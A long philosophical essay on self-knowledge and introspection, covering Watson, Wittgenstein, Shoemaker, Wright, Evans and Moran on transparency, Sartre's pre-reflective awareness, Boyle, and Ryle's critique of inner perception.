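In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson went further, proposing that psychology should aim to predict and control behavior and should do without introspection. He observed that when a result fails to repeat, physicists and chemists blame the apparatus or the conditions, while psychologists using introspection blamed the observer's poor training. He predicted that unless psychologists gave up the method, they would still be arguing about the qualities of sensations two hundred years later.

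Watson was right that the imageless-thought dispute could not be settled, but he rejected a whole method because it failed on one type of question. Wundt's observers had done well when their reports could be checked, and later psychologists found ways to check reports that had seemed uncheckable. In 1960 George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of letters. They said they had seen all of it but could name only about four letters. When he signaled a row just after the grid disappeared, they could name most of the letters in whichever row he chose. They could not have known in advance which row to remember, so they must have kept nearly the whole grid for a moment, much as they had said. People could do well on Sperling's task only if their report was roughly true. Neither Külpe nor Titchener had a task on which people with imageless thoughts would perform differently from people with faint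 images.

The fault therefore lay partly with the theories, which each school used to classify an experience that both seem to have had, and partly with introspection, which gave the observers no way to correct the classification. Even a perfect description would not have told the man what he wants to know. Titchener himself held that introspection describes a conscious process but never explains it, so causes must always be inferred. Watt's observers, for example, did not discover by introspecting that the task was still guiding them during the search. Watt could infer this by changing the task and comparing their answers, and Watson could have accepted that evidence without believing anything the observers said about their thoughts.

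## Wittgenstein on the unseen subject and on statements about oneself, 1921 to 1953

Psychologists at Würzburg and Cornell disagreed about what thinkers find when they look inward. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) approached the same subject through language. In his first book, published in German in 1921, he argued that whoever describes the world cannot be one of the things described. He later came to think that people who say "I am in pain" are usually not describing anything they have observed. This did not explain why we normally take people's word about their own minds. Gareth Evans and Richard Moran later offered an explanation for what people say about their beliefs.

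### The book and the eye

Wittgenstein's argument about the subject takes up little more than a page of the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922), in remarks 5.6 to 5.641. It begins by claiming that the limits of my language are the limits of my world. Wittgenstein held at the time that a sentence is a picture of a possible state of affairs, and that people can say whatever they can think. To state the limits of thought, I would have to think about what is on both sides of them, which is impossible. He infers that solipsism, the doctrine that only my own mind and its contents exist, gets something right. The solipsist wants to say that the world is *my* world. Wittgenstein thinks nobody can say this, but that it shows itself in the fact that the only language I understand sets the limits of what I can describe.

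Wittgenstein writes that there is no such thing as the subject that thinks. He imagines writing a book called "The World as I Found It". It would have to report on his body and say which parts obeyed his will, but it could never mention the subject who found all this. He concludes that the subject is a limit of the world and does not belong to it.

He then considers someone who says that the subject is related to the world as the eye is to what it sees. "But you do not really see the eye," he replies, and nothing in the field of sight lets us conclude that an eye sees it. The "I" of the solipsist shrinks to a point without size, and only the world remains. In the last remark, he distinguishes this philosophical "I" from the human being, the body, and the soul that psychology studies.

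The book and the eye illustrate the conclusion better than they prove it. *Wittgenstein on the subject and solipsism* (Speaks, 2007) sets out an argument for it from Robert Fogelin. If the subject were an object in the world, it would be the object that uses sentences to picture facts. Once a subject has given the sentence "The phone is on the table" its meaning, that sentence cannot fail to picture the phone on the table. There would then be a necessary connection between objects in the world, which the *Tractatus* does not allow. Anyone who thinks that a person's use of a sentence is an ordinary fact that might have been otherwise can reject this argument and hold that the user of the sentence is in the world.

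The comparison with the eye proves less. In a mirror, a man can see the very eye he is seeing with. He can also learn a good deal about it without one. A surveyor can often tell from a photograph where the camera stood, though the camera isn't in the picture. Similarly, the man can tell where he is looking from by noticing that near things hide distant ones, and that everything doubles when he presses on one eyeball. The surveyor does rely on knowledge of light and lenses that is not in the photograph, as Wittgenstein could reply, but this shows only that the conclusion needs further premises, as most conclusions do.

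Wittgenstein could also reply that mirrors show only the physical eye, and that he never denied that people can study themselves as human beings. But the physical eye made the comparison convincing. The comparison supports only the modest point that the place from which someone draws a scene is not one of the things in the drawing.

In remark 5.6331, Wittgenstein adds that the field of sight does not have a certain shape, and he sketches that shape. Most editions print the sketch as an eye inside the outline of its own visual field. Bazzocchi (2014), in *A Significant 'False Perception' of Wittgenstein's Draft on Mind's Eye*, argues that this misrepresents the drafts, in which Wittgenstein draws a visual field in the ordinary way in order to criticize it. On this reading, he objects to giving the field any boundary or shape from which we could infer an eye, rather than to putting the eye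 inside the field, as the usual reading holds. He rejects the sketch either way, so the dispute is more about what mistake he had in mind than about his conclusion.

The man whose sister does not answer could include his implicit premises in his copy of "The World as I Found It". He could write that he takes silence as a sign of anger, since this is a fact about a human being. According to Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, however, a picture cannot depict its own *form of representation*, which is what it must share with a situation to picture it at all. A sentence about a phone and a table can picture their arrangement, but not what enables it to do so. This limit applies to the conditions for saying anything, so the man can still observe beliefs like "she usually answers".

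### Two uses of "I"

In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933 and 1934, Wittgenstein distinguishes two uses of "I". A speaker uses "I" *as object* in sentences like "My arm is broken" or "I have a bump on my forehead". These sentences can be wrong about whose body is involved. After an accident, for example, a man might see his neighbor's broken arm beside him and think it is his own. A speaker uses "I" *as subject* in "I have toothache" or "I think it will rain", and cannot make that mistake. Wittgenstein thought it would be nonsense to ask someone with a toothache, "Are you sure that it's *you* who have pains?"

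This gives a less mysterious explanation of why the thinker seemed to be missing. When the man says that he has toothache, he does not first recognize anyone as himself, so he should not be surprised if he looks for what he recognized and finds nothing. Because he does not recognize himself by his face or his hands, it is tempting to suppose that he must recognize a bodiless "I" that lives in his body. Wittgenstein thought this temptation lay behind Descartes's idea of the self.

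Scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein accepted the distinction. Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, argues that he did not hold the view later philosophers found in the passage. *Wittgenstein and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* defends the usual reading against her. It points out that Wittgenstein stops to rephrase the point about error in the way he would prefer, which would be odd if he were warning readers against it.

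The same essay shows that the two uses do not divide neatly into statements about the body and statements about the mind. A man can normally feel that his legs are crossed, so he doesn't have to work out whose legs they are. If a doctor has numbed them, he has to look, and he might mistake someone else's legs for his own. "My legs are crossed" can therefore belong to either use, depending on how he knows it.

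Sydney Shoemaker made the distinction precise in 1968. A statement "*a* is F" is open to *error through misidentification* if a speaker could know that some particular thing is F, but wrongly say that *a* is F only because he mistakes that thing for *a*. Otherwise it is immune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) stresses that immunity depends on the speaker's grounds. If a patient called Smith feels jealous, she cannot be wrong about who feels jealous. But if she concludes that she is jealous because she overhears her analyst say "Smith is jealous", she can be wrong about who is, because he may mean another Smith.

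A stricter test, which the philosopher James Pryor made well known, is whether a speaker who gave up the claim about himself would still have grounds for thinking it true of someone. If the man in the accident learns that the broken arm is not his, he still has good reason to think that someone's arm is broken. But if he became convinced that he had no headache, what he felt would give him no reason to think that anybody had one.

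Shoemaker had already argued in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Identity* (1963) that nobody could know first-person statements by observing a self. The book begins with a puzzle about seeing a tree. To learn by observation that Jones sees a tree, I have to observe both Jones and the tree. To know that *I* see a tree, I apparently need to observe only the tree, yet my statement also seems to be about two things, me and the tree. Bertrand Russell once concluded that I must also be directly aware of myself.

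Shoemaker's reply is close to the objection about recognition that Henrich later drew from Fichte. If I observed a self seeing the tree, I could recognize it as me only if I already knew something about myself. Even if the only self I could ever observe were my own, I would still have to know that I was the one observing it, which is the kind of knowledge the observation was supposed to explain.

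Shoemaker uses this argument to explain why "I have toothache" cannot pick out the wrong person, since the speaker makes no identification that could go wrong. This explanation may be incomplete. In *Three Questions About Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, Merlo thinks philosophers have yet to explain satisfactorily why statements about one's own mental states have this immunity, or even what it consists in.

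This security is also narrow. The Encyclopedia notes that someone might mistake a feeling of cold for pain and still be right that the feeling is theirs. Likewise, the man might think he feels worried when he actually feels guilty. Shoemaker's argument guarantees only that he has not mistaken someone else's feeling for his own, and does not establish what produced the feeling.

### Expressing a state and reporting it

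In *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, Wittgenstein questioned whether "I am in pain" is a report. When a child hurts himself, he cries. Adults teach him exclamations and later sentences, which Wittgenstein suggested replace the crying. Philosophers call such statements *avowals*. A person who avows a state expresses it directly, without inferring it from evidence.

Part of Wittgenstein's case is that observation requires the possibility of error, because how things seem to an observer may differ from how they are. He imagined someone who names a private sensation and can rely only on his own impression to recognize it when he has it again. Vaaja, in *Wittgenstein's "Inner and Outer"*, quotes his conclusion that whatever seems right to this person will be right, which means that "here we can't talk about 'right'". Wittgenstein thought that checking one memory against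 another would not help, and compared it to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that a story in it is true. The comparison is a little unfair, since two memories, unlike two copies of a paper, can disagree, but he was right that the person has no check outside his own impressions.

Wittgenstein had a different reason for denying that people observe their intentions. Suppose the man says, "I intend to go and see her." If he were reporting an event in his mind, his later actions would have no bearing on whether it had happened. Yet if he stays at home all week, although nothing prevents him and he has not changed his mind, his friends will doubt that he ever intended to go. The same is true of hopes and expectations. A person's later actions count for or against the claim, and nobody can observe them when the claim is made.

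Near the end of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein wrote that I can know what someone else is thinking, but not what I am thinking. He meant that we say someone "knows" something only where they could also have doubted it, checked it or found it out, not that people are ignorant of their own thoughts. A friend can find out what a man is thinking, but the man himself does not find it out. Critics can reply that "I know what I am thinking" sounds odd because it is too obvious to be worth saying, and that it could still be true.

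If avowals only express states, as a cry does, that would explain why nobody asks for the evidence behind them. One objection is that "I am in pain" implies that someone is in pain and can appear inside a longer sentence, as in "If I am in pain, I'd better take an aspirin," while a cry can do neither. Crispin Wright (1998), in *Self-knowledge: the Wittgensteinian Legacy*, does not think this objection succeeds. "I promise to be on time" can also appear inside longer sentences, yet someone who says it is normally making a promise, not describing one. A sentence can therefore have content that is true or false even if people mainly use it to do something other than state that content.

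Wright offers a better objection to the view that "I am in pain" has special authority only because it is an expression of pain. Suppose a secret agent under torture shows no sign of pain, while his torturers follow it on their instruments. On this view the agent, who expresses nothing, can know about his pain only from evidence. The torturers have more evidence, so they would know about his pain better than he does, which is absurd. A person can also think "My headache has gone" in silence, and that thought has the same authority as the spoken words.

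Wittgenstein probably did not hold this simple view. He wrote that a cry is not a description but that "there are transitions", and that "I am afraid" may be closer to a cry on one occasion than on another. Vaaja therefore reads him as allowing people to use such words to express a state, describe it, or do some of both.

### Wright's objection

Wright sets out what a theory of avowals has to explain. We don't ask people how they can tell they have a headache. We normally accept what they say, and we are puzzled if they say they don't know. He thinks a sincere statement about a sensation is guaranteed to be true if the speaker understands the words. Statements about beliefs, hopes and intentions have less authority because people can deceive themselves, but we still can't treat someone as wrong about these in general. A man may be so bad at telling colors apart that his friends stop trusting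 him about colors. But if they distrusted everything he said about what he believed and wanted, while granting that he was sincere and understood the words, they could hardly regard him as having beliefs and wants at all.

Not every statement about one's own attitudes has this authority. Wright's example is Jane Austen's Emma, who learns that her friend Harriet is in love with Mr Knightley. Emma is surprised by how much this upsets her, and after a few minutes' thought she realizes that she wants Knightley for herself. She has interpreted her own reaction, so it makes sense to ask for her evidence, and a real person in her position could be wrong. She does not have to infer that the news upsets her. The man who infers his premise the next morning, like Emma, has authority over what he felt but not over what he assumed.

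Wright thinks it is hopeless to explain avowals as reports of inner observation, like descriptions of what one sees in a kaleidoscope. Someone else could always take a turn at the kaleidoscope, but nobody could take over another person's authority about their own headache. The explanation would therefore require an inner scene that only one person could ever observe, which would make it hard to see how anyone knows about other minds.

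According to Wright, Wittgenstein rejected the demand for an explanation. On this view, it is simply a rule of talking about minds that we accept what people avow about themselves, unless we can make better sense of them by overruling it. The rule does not follow from any special access they have. Wittgenstein wrote, in another context, that we should say only that "this language game is played".

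Wright objects that this leaves the authority of avowals unexplained and gives no reason to stop asking about it. Wittgenstein claimed that philosophers go wrong because they treat avowals like reports of observation. But that diagnosis assumes that we can properly ask how observers come to know what they report. Someone then has to show why we can't properly ask the same about avowals, and showing this would itself be philosophical explanation. Without it, Wright thinks, we are being offered a rule with no reason to accept it. He does not rule out that somebody might one day show that the question has no answer, but he denies that Wittgenstein did.

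### Answering by looking at the world

People can know what they believe by considering whether it is true, without inner observation or a bare rule. In Evans's example from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), a person asked whether they think there will be a third world war answers by considering whether there will be one. Philosophers call this feature of belief *transparency*, because a person who asks about the belief looks through it to the world.

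Suppose a manager has interviewed two people for a job, and a colleague asks whether she believes the first would do it better. She thinks about the candidates rather than searching her mind for a belief. She remembers that the first did well on the written test and had the stronger references, decides that he would do the job better, and answers, "Yes, I believe he would."

The philosopher Alex Byrne argues that the manager's reasoning is safe, even though facts about a candidate seem to be poor evidence about her own mind. She can reason from "He would do it better" only if she believes it, so her conclusion that she believes it will be true.

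Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that she is making up her mind, not collecting evidence about herself. When she settles the question about the candidate, she also settles what she believes, so she speaks with the authority of someone who has made a decision rather than that of a well-placed witness. This gives Wright part of the explanation he asked for. It works for beliefs and intentions, since people can say what they intend by deciding what to do. It does not work for sensations, because nobody decides whether they have a toothache by weighing reasons.

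Moran himself recognized another limit of the method. A patient may accept from her therapist that she believes her brother betrayed her, and still answer "no" when she considers whether he did. She knows about the belief only as another person might, from her behavior and the therapist's interpretation. The transparent method gives her the answer she endorses but does not reveal the belief that influences her.

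The same thing can happen to the manager. Suppose she met the first candidate in the morning and the second at the end of a long day, and would have preferred whichever of them came first. Her colleague asks whether the time of day affected her choice. Going over the candidates again will not tell her, because the question is about what caused her judgment. She might instead ask herself whether people interviewed in the morning do better work. She can truthfully answer that she does not believe they do, but her tiredness may still have decided her choice. Wittgenstein had drawn a related distinction in the *Blue Book*, writing that people can state their reasons without investigation, whereas a claim about causes is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

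Unstated premises cause a further difficulty, because the method needs a proposition to start from. If the colleague asks whether she believes that the references were honest, the manager can think about the people who wrote them and say yes. But if neither thinks of the question, the method gives them no way to find it. And her "yes" would not show that she had relied on the references' honesty when she made her choice.

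## Sartre: awareness before reflection and what reflection adds, 1936 to 1943

The manager who says "Yes, I believe he would" has been thinking about a candidate, not herself, yet she seems to have had some awareness of her own thinking. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre (1957) tried to describe this kind of awareness in *The Transcendence of the Ego*, an essay first published in French in 1936–37. He held that people are aware of thinking and perceiving while they do it, without observing it, and that they find an "I" only when they reflect. He also thought that reflection often adds something that was not in the experience. He could therefore explain how someone can be sincere about their own mind and still be wrong.

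### Two distinctions

Sartre started from phenomenology, the study of experience as people live through it. Its founder, the German philosopher Edmund Husserl, held that consciousness is always consciousness *of* something. Sartre took this to mean that consciousness has no contents. On this view, a woman who looks at a table is conscious of the table itself, not of a picture of it in her mind.

In Sartre's terms, a person looking at a table is *positionally* conscious of the table because she takes it as her object. She is also aware of seeing it, but only *non-positionally*, because she does not make the seeing a second object.

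Sartre's distinction between reflective and unreflective experience is different from his distinction between positional and non-positional consciousness. An experience is reflective if its object is another of the person's own experiences, and unreflective if its object is anything else. Someone absorbed in a novel is positionally conscious of the hero and non-positionally conscious of reading, and she is not reflecting. If she then thinks, "I've been reading for an hour," she is reflecting, because her reading has become her object. But she is aware of having this thought only non-positionally, just as she was aware of reading. Every experience, reflective or not, therefore involves both kinds of awareness. If the two distinctions were the same, she could become aware of her reading only by reflecting on it, which Sartre denies.

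Brentano had come close to this view when he said that someone looking at a mug is aware in passing of seeing it. According to Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brentano still treated the seeing as a secondary object, whereas Husserl and Sartre did not treat it as an object at all.

### Running for a tram

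A man running after a tram is conscious of the tram as something he has to catch, and he is non-positionally aware of chasing it. Sartre claims that no "I" appears in the man's experience until he reflects.

Husserl had come to believe that an "I" stands behind every experience. The usual reason for this belief is that something must hold a person's experiences together and make them hers. Sartre thought neither task required an "I". If a woman adds two and two on a thousand occasions, the fact that two and two make four unites those occasions, and this fact is not part of her mind. Her experiences are also connected in time, because each one retains those just before it, as Husserl had explained without mentioning an "I". Sartre says her experiences are hers because each person's consciousness is by nature separate from everyone else's, but he asserts this more than he argues for it.

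Sartre accepted Kant's statement that the "I think" must be *able* to accompany all my representations. Kant was asking what must be possible, and Sartre thought this left open whether an "I" is actually present each time.

Descartes found an "I" whenever he examined his thinking, which seemed to settle whether thought contains an "I" before reflection. Sartre replied that Descartes found it by reflecting. When Descartes thinks "I am doubting", he is thinking about his doubt, whereas the doubt itself was about whatever he found doubtful. These are two experiences, and the "I" is part of what he finds in the second. His finding therefore doesn't show whether the "I" was there before he reflected or appeared because he did.

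To decide between these, Sartre needed to examine an unreflective experience without reflecting on it. So he recalled a time when he had been reading, bringing back the lines and the scene and letting his awareness of reading return with them, without examining that awareness. He found the book and its heroes but no "I". He noted that Titchener, the psychologist at Cornell, had also reported that his self was often absent from his consciousness.

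Sartre foresaw the objection that memory is fallible, while reflection on a present thought is certain. He answered that reflection is certain only about the experience a person is reflecting on now. Once the reading is over, "I was reading" is also a memory, and a less reliable one, because reflecting on an experience changes it. This answer weakens the case for preferring "I was reading", but it does not show that his own memory of reading, without an "I", is right. He may have overlooked a faint "I", just as the Würzburg observers may have overlooked faint images.

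He therefore also gave a theoretical argument. Like any object, an "I" would have features that a person had yet to discover, but Sartre held that nothing in a person's consciousness is hidden from that person. Anyone who believes in unconscious mental processes can reject that premise. Sartre concluded that the "I" is an object that people put together from their actions, moods and traits, and that it is as much in the world as another person's self.

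Sartre used the same reasoning against a theory about hidden premises. The seventeenth-century moralist François de La Rochefoucauld held that self-love is hidden behind all kinds of feelings. On this theory, a man who helps his friend Peter does so to end the discomfort that Peter's suffering causes him. Sartre objected that the man is conscious only of Peter, as someone who needs help. To aim at ending his own discomfort, he would first have to reflect on it, and he hasn't. The theorists had explained an unreflective act by a premise that a person could acquire only by reflecting. Sartre's objection is a fair warning against reading premises into people, but the discomfort could still have caused the help without being its aim, just as a sleeper who is cold pulls up the blanket without any aim concerning her own temperature.

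Sartre replaced hidden motives with the proposal that people's attitudes first appear to them as qualities of things. The helper finds that Peter *needs helping*. *L'Être et le Néant* (*Being and Nothingness*, 1943) adds the example of an angry man to whom his opponent's face seems to be asking for a punch. To the man whose sister does not answer, the silence itself may seem hostile. If so, he would not find his rule that silence is a sign of anger by looking inward, because the rule affects how the silence seems to him. He could notice that the silence seemed hostile, but he would still have to work out which belief or habit made it seem so.

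### Counting cigarettes

In the introduction to *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre argues for non-positional awareness. He claims that a woman who knows there is a table in front of her must be conscious of knowing it. Otherwise she would be conscious without being aware that she was, which he considers absurd. If this awareness also meant knowing an object, it would start the regress that Fichte found in theories of reflection. Sartre concludes that she is aware of her knowing without knowing it as an object.

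Sartre describes this awareness as part of the experience itself. Just as a physical object cannot exist without three dimensions, in his view a pleasure cannot exist without awareness of it, so nobody has the pleasure first and notices it afterwards. He put the "of" in "consciousness of self" in parentheses because French grammar required the word, but it wrongly suggested that the self was an object of this consciousness.

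Sartre's example is a man who counts the cigarettes in his case and finds twelve. The man sees the number as a fact about the cigarettes, and he may not have thought about himself at all. But if someone asks what he is doing, he replies at once, "I am counting." Sartre takes this as a sign that the man was already aware of counting. He adds that the man could not count without this awareness, since he has to treat each number as part of a single task.

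The "I" in this answer may be an empty concept. In the earlier essay, Sartre imagined a busy man who says, "I am trying to hang this picture," without pausing in his work. Sartre held that this man has not reflected and that his "I" is empty, much like the thought of a chair when no chair is there.

Sartre also mentions children who, in tests by the psychologist Jean Piaget, could add but could not explain afterwards how they had done it. He uses this example against the French philosopher Alain, who had said that to know is to know that one knows. The example also suggests that non-positional awareness covers little, since a child may be able to say that she is adding but have no idea what steps she took. If other reasoning is similar, people are aware of what they are working out but not of every rule they use to do it.

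In *Reflexivity, Agency and Normativity*, Huang (2025) thinks that Sartre's introduction raises a problem without solving it. Non-positional awareness must not present a person to herself as an object, or the regress returns, yet it must still be awareness of *herself*. Huang illustrates the second requirement with John Perry's story of a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket and then realizes that he is the one making the mess. Non-positional awareness has to contain something like this realization, but without the reflection. Huang finds Sartre's answer later in the book, where he describes people as always aware of falling short of an ideal of completeness, as a crescent moon falls short of a full one. This makes the theory more coherent, but it relies on a large claim about human beings that the cigarette case does not support.

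### Hating Peter

In another of Sartre's examples, a man sees Peter and feels a surge of revulsion and anger. He reflects and thinks, "I hate him." Sartre believes the man cannot be wrong that he feels revulsion now. But when the man says he hates Peter, he implies that he hated him yesterday, even while he was busy with other things, and that he will go on hating him. If he said only that Peter repels him at the moment, he would no longer be talking about hatred. His present revulsion cannot include this past and future hatred, so he can always doubt that he hates Peter.

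Sartre calls reflection *pure* when it keeps to what the experience contains and *impure* when it goes beyond that. For example, a person may shout "I detest you" and then take it back, explaining that he spoke in anger. His first reflection on the feeling was impure, and his second was pure.

Sartre regards hatred as real. He thinks people encounter their hatred through their revulsion, much as they see a whole inkstand although only one side faces them. In both cases, later experience may correct them.

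The man may also conclude from several hatreds that he is spiteful. He then supposes that his spiteful character produced his hatred and that his hatred produced the revulsion, although he learned of both his character and his hatred from moments like this one. Asked why he was so unpleasant to Peter, he replies, "Because I detest him," sincerely offering as a cause something he has put together from his feelings.

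This explains one way honest self-reports go wrong, but impure reflection can also produce true ones. The man may really have hated Peter for years. Sartre says that someone who wants to know whether he is lazy or hardworking should ask people who know him, or collect facts about himself as if about somebody else. But he thinks this outside view would still be false, because it pieces together from fragments something the person experiences as a whole. That seems too strong, since a friend who has watched the man avoid Peter for ten years has good evidence of hatred.

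Sartre may also have been too confident about pure reflection. Gallagher and Zahavi hold that people cannot be wrong about whose experience they are having, but can be wrong about many other things about it. The man might mistake fear for revulsion. Even if an experience is exactly as it appears, as Sartre would reply, calling it "revulsion" means comparing it with other experiences, and the man could get that comparison wrong. Pure reflection also would not show that Peter caused the feeling, since the man may have slept badly and been ready to find anyone repellent.

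In *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre added that impure reflection comes first in daily life, and that people achieve pure reflection only through a kind of purification, which he did not describe in that book. He said that pure reflection teaches people nothing new, because they only recognize what they were already aware of. He compared an experience under reflection to a man writing who knows that somebody behind him is watching. If reflection changes an experience in this way, it is hard to see how even a report based on pure reflection could describe the experience exactly as it was before.

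Sartre also extended the certainty of reflection beyond the present moment. Descartes's doubt depended on reasons he already had, and he meant to keep doubting until he found better ones, so "I am doubting" covers more than an instant. Sartre now thought people could be certain of such things, although they often go wrong when they recall past feelings. He explained that Descartes's past reasons were still active in his present doubt, whereas someone who recalls an old feeling makes it an object. This makes the example of Peter less clear than it was in 1936, because past injuries may likewise be active in the man's present revulsion.

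### Whether awareness needs a further thought

Higher-order theorists such as Rosenthal hold that a mental state is made conscious by a further thought about it, which is usually unconscious itself. They reject the first step of Sartre's regress argument because they distinguish being conscious *of* something from a mental state's being conscious. Someone who perceives a table but has no further thought about that perception still perceives the table, but unconsciously. Sartre found the idea of an unconscious consciousness absurd, but the phrase sounds contradictory only because it uses "conscious" in both senses.

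Gallagher and Zahavi accept that an unconscious thought would stop the regress. They object that it leaves consciousness unexplained, because they do not see how two states that are not conscious on their own could produce an experience when one is about the other. A higher-order theorist can answer that things often have properties because of how they relate to other things. A singer is famous because many people know of her, and those people need not be famous. The disagreement is then over whether a state can become conscious by being thought about, as a singer becomes famous by being known, or whether consciousness is more like warmth, which nobody gains by being thought about. The regress argument does not help decide this, because both theories avoid the regress.

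Gallagher and Zahavi also argue from the claim that each of my experiences feels like *mine*. They think Hume overlooked this when he searched his perceptions for a self, because he took it for granted that the perceptions were his own. They say that anyone who denies that experiences feel this way must hold either that I have no access to my own mind or that my mind appears to me just as other people's minds do. But a higher-order theorist can instead hold that I have thoughts about my own states without observing or inferring them, and that nobody else can have such thoughts about my states.

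Their claim also goes beyond what Sartre wrote in 1936, when he called unreflective experience impersonal. By 1943 he had changed his mind, and Huang quotes him as saying that consciousness "makes itself personal" from the moment it arises. Scholars disagree about whether the early Sartre thought that all consciousness involves self-awareness. Rodríguez Navas, in *Does consciousness necessitate self-awareness?*, argues that he did not, and that Zahavi and others have misread the 1936 essay. This reading is hard to reconcile with Sartre's statement that to be conscious is to be conscious of oneself, which he calls the law of consciousness.

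Whatever Sartre believed, the claim is difficult to test. A driver may arrive home with no memory of the last few miles, although she must have seen the road to stay on it. She may have been aware of seeing it and then forgotten, or she may never have been aware of seeing it. Her lack of memory fits both.

### What the counter knew before anyone asked

The example of the man counting cigarettes has a similar problem. He might answer "I am counting" because, when he hears the question, he remembers having just reached nine. His quick reply would then show that he remembers the last few seconds, but not that he was aware of counting before anyone asked. Sartre could say that people remember only what they were aware of, but he would need a separate argument for that. His other point, that nobody could count without being aware of the task, is also open to doubt, because a turnstile counts the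 people who pass through it without being aware of anything.

Gallagher and Zahavi can reply that this kind of memory is part of the experience. They follow Husserl, who argued that people can hear a melody only because they retain the notes just past, along with their own hearing of them. The man's sense of having just reached nine would then be part of his experience of reaching ten. If they are right, memory and awareness are not rival explanations of his answer. They also think this structure limits reflection, which always comes slightly after the experience it examines and never includes the moment of reflecting itself.

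Another explanation appeals to what the man intends. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, draws on the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people normally know what they are doing on purpose without observing themselves. The man intends to count the cigarettes, and when someone asks, he puts his intention into words. On this view, his implicit awareness of counting is only his ability to tell people that he is counting without having to find it out. This explains his quick answer without requiring a special awareness alongside the counting.

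Roessler proposed this in reply to Matthew Boyle, who has revived Sartre's distinction to explain transparency. In *Transparency and reflection*, Boyle (2020) argues that people can tell what they believe by thinking about the world because they already have a non-positional awareness of their beliefs, which reflection turns into explicit knowledge. In a 2024 book with the same title, he adds that someone who judges that a war is coming treats the question as closed, and is thereby implicitly aware of believing it. She doesn't need the concept of belief to have this awareness, only to say "I believe it."

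Boyle rejects the idea that people infer their beliefs from their judgments. Roessler quotes his remark that if someone explained her beliefs that way, he would ask to speak to "the believer herself", not her biographer. Roessler agrees, but thinks Boyle's own theory risks the same mistake. If implicit awareness is already knowledge *that* one believes something, it seems to require the concept of belief, and Boyle says it doesn't. If it is something less, the person gains new knowledge when she reflects, and her implicit awareness serves as her evidence, much as a biographer's notes would. Roessler suggests that Boyle might avoid this problem by allowing that a person can grasp the concept implicitly, like a speaker who always uses "I" and "me" correctly but has never learned any grammar.

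*Nonpositional Consciousness and the Form of Thinking* raises a different worry, that Boyle's account may break up the unity of the person who sees, judges and acts. The paper draws on Kant's "I think" for a remedy.

If Boyle is right, people may be implicitly aware of some of their unstated premises. A manager who relies on a candidate's references without wondering whether they are honest is treating that question as closed. Boyle could say that she is implicitly aware of believing they are honest and could make this explicit if her colleague asked. But the tiredness that may have swayed her is not an answer to any question, so his account doesn't imply that she is implicitly aware of any effect it had on her choice.

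## Ryle: why no comment on oneself covers itself, 1949

Sartre held that a man counting cigarettes can say at once what he is doing because he was already aware of it. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) explained this kind of knowledge without appealing to such awareness. On his account, people know what they are doing in that they are ready to take the next step and to answer questions about it. He argued that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. He also tried to explain why someone looking for their own "I" always seems to arrive a moment too late.

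### Against inner perception

Ryle attacked a picture of the mind that he traced to Descartes and mocked as the dogma of "the Ghost in the Machine". In his description, a person leads one life in the body, which anyone can watch, and another in the mind, which only that person can watch. Consciousness is supposed to make each mental event known to that person as it happens, without effort, and introspection is supposed to let them deliberately look inward at some of those events. Many philosophers had held that neither could go wrong.

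Ryle thought that no one could be conscious of everything in their own mind. Suppose a student infers that each angle of an equilateral triangle is 60 degrees. If she is conscious of every event in her mind, she is conscious of making this inference. She must then also be conscious of that consciousness, and so on through what Ryle called an infinite number of onion-skins. This is close to Fichte's regress, and a philosopher can give the same reply, that the outermost skin can be unconscious. But a philosopher who gives that reply accepts that people are not conscious of everything in their minds.

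Introspection seems to require attending to two things at once. A man who watches himself resolve to get up early has to attend to his plan and also observe himself attending to it. Comte had called this impossible and Mill only difficult. Ryle admitted that the objection might not rule out introspection, since some drivers can hold a conversation while they steer.

He then asked how far anyone could divide their attention. Suppose a woman can manage at most three acts of attention at once. She can make a plan, watch herself planning and watch that watching, but she can't also watch the third act. If she knows she is performing it, she knows this by some means other than introspection. Ryle concluded that if some of her knowledge of her own mind doesn't come from introspection, it is doubtful that any does. That step is weak, because people learn some things by hearing, and that is no reason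 to doubt that they learn others by sight. The rest of the argument is sound, but she may still be able to examine the third act a moment later.

Ryle's last objection, which he credited to Hume, is that a man in a panic can't study it calmly, because if he were calm he would not be in a panic. The same is true of fury and of helpless laughter at a joke. But observers don't have to be calm to get something right. The man may notice that he is frightened and that his heart is pounding, even if he can't study the panic well until it passes.

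### Retrospection and ordinary evidence

People can examine a panic afterwards by remembering it, and Ryle saw no reason why they could not examine every other state in the same way. He called this *retrospection* and thought it was part of what people mean when they talk about catching themselves doing something, since a man who catches himself humming has already hummed the first few notes. People can catch themselves scratching as well as daydreaming, and they can report sums they did on paper as well as in their heads, so retrospection is not limited to private events.

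Mill had given memory the same task, but Ryle said more about its limits. Memories fade and mix with other things, and even an accurate memory may explain nothing. A woman may vividly remember yesterday's twinge and still not know whether it was compassion or guilt.

To find out, she needs the kind of evidence she would use about somebody else. Ryle's fullest example is a student who claims to have understood an argument. His teacher can ask him to put it in his own words, invent an illustration, draw a further conclusion from it or answer objections. To know whether he has understood it, the student has to pass the same tests. He may have had a sudden feeling of understanding, but he will withdraw his claim if he can't paraphrase the argument. Ryle thought the main differences between the student's testing and the teacher's were that the student would test himself silently and would probably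 be too easily satisfied.

People generally have more evidence about themselves than others do, but they are worse placed to judge it. A lazy pupil hears all of his own excuses, but he has to judge them himself. People may also understand their own behavior only up to a point. Ryle describes a man who knows that he is whistling but not that he is doing it to look calm. He might know that too, and still not know that he is nervous because of a guilty conscience.

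According to Ryle, the best evidence is what people say when they are not choosing their words. Someone who grumbles at a knotted shoelace reveals his annoyance without trying to report it. If the man whose sister does not answer mutters "Typical!", he gives anyone in the room a clue to one of his premises, that she often ignores him. He can use the clue too, if he listens to himself.

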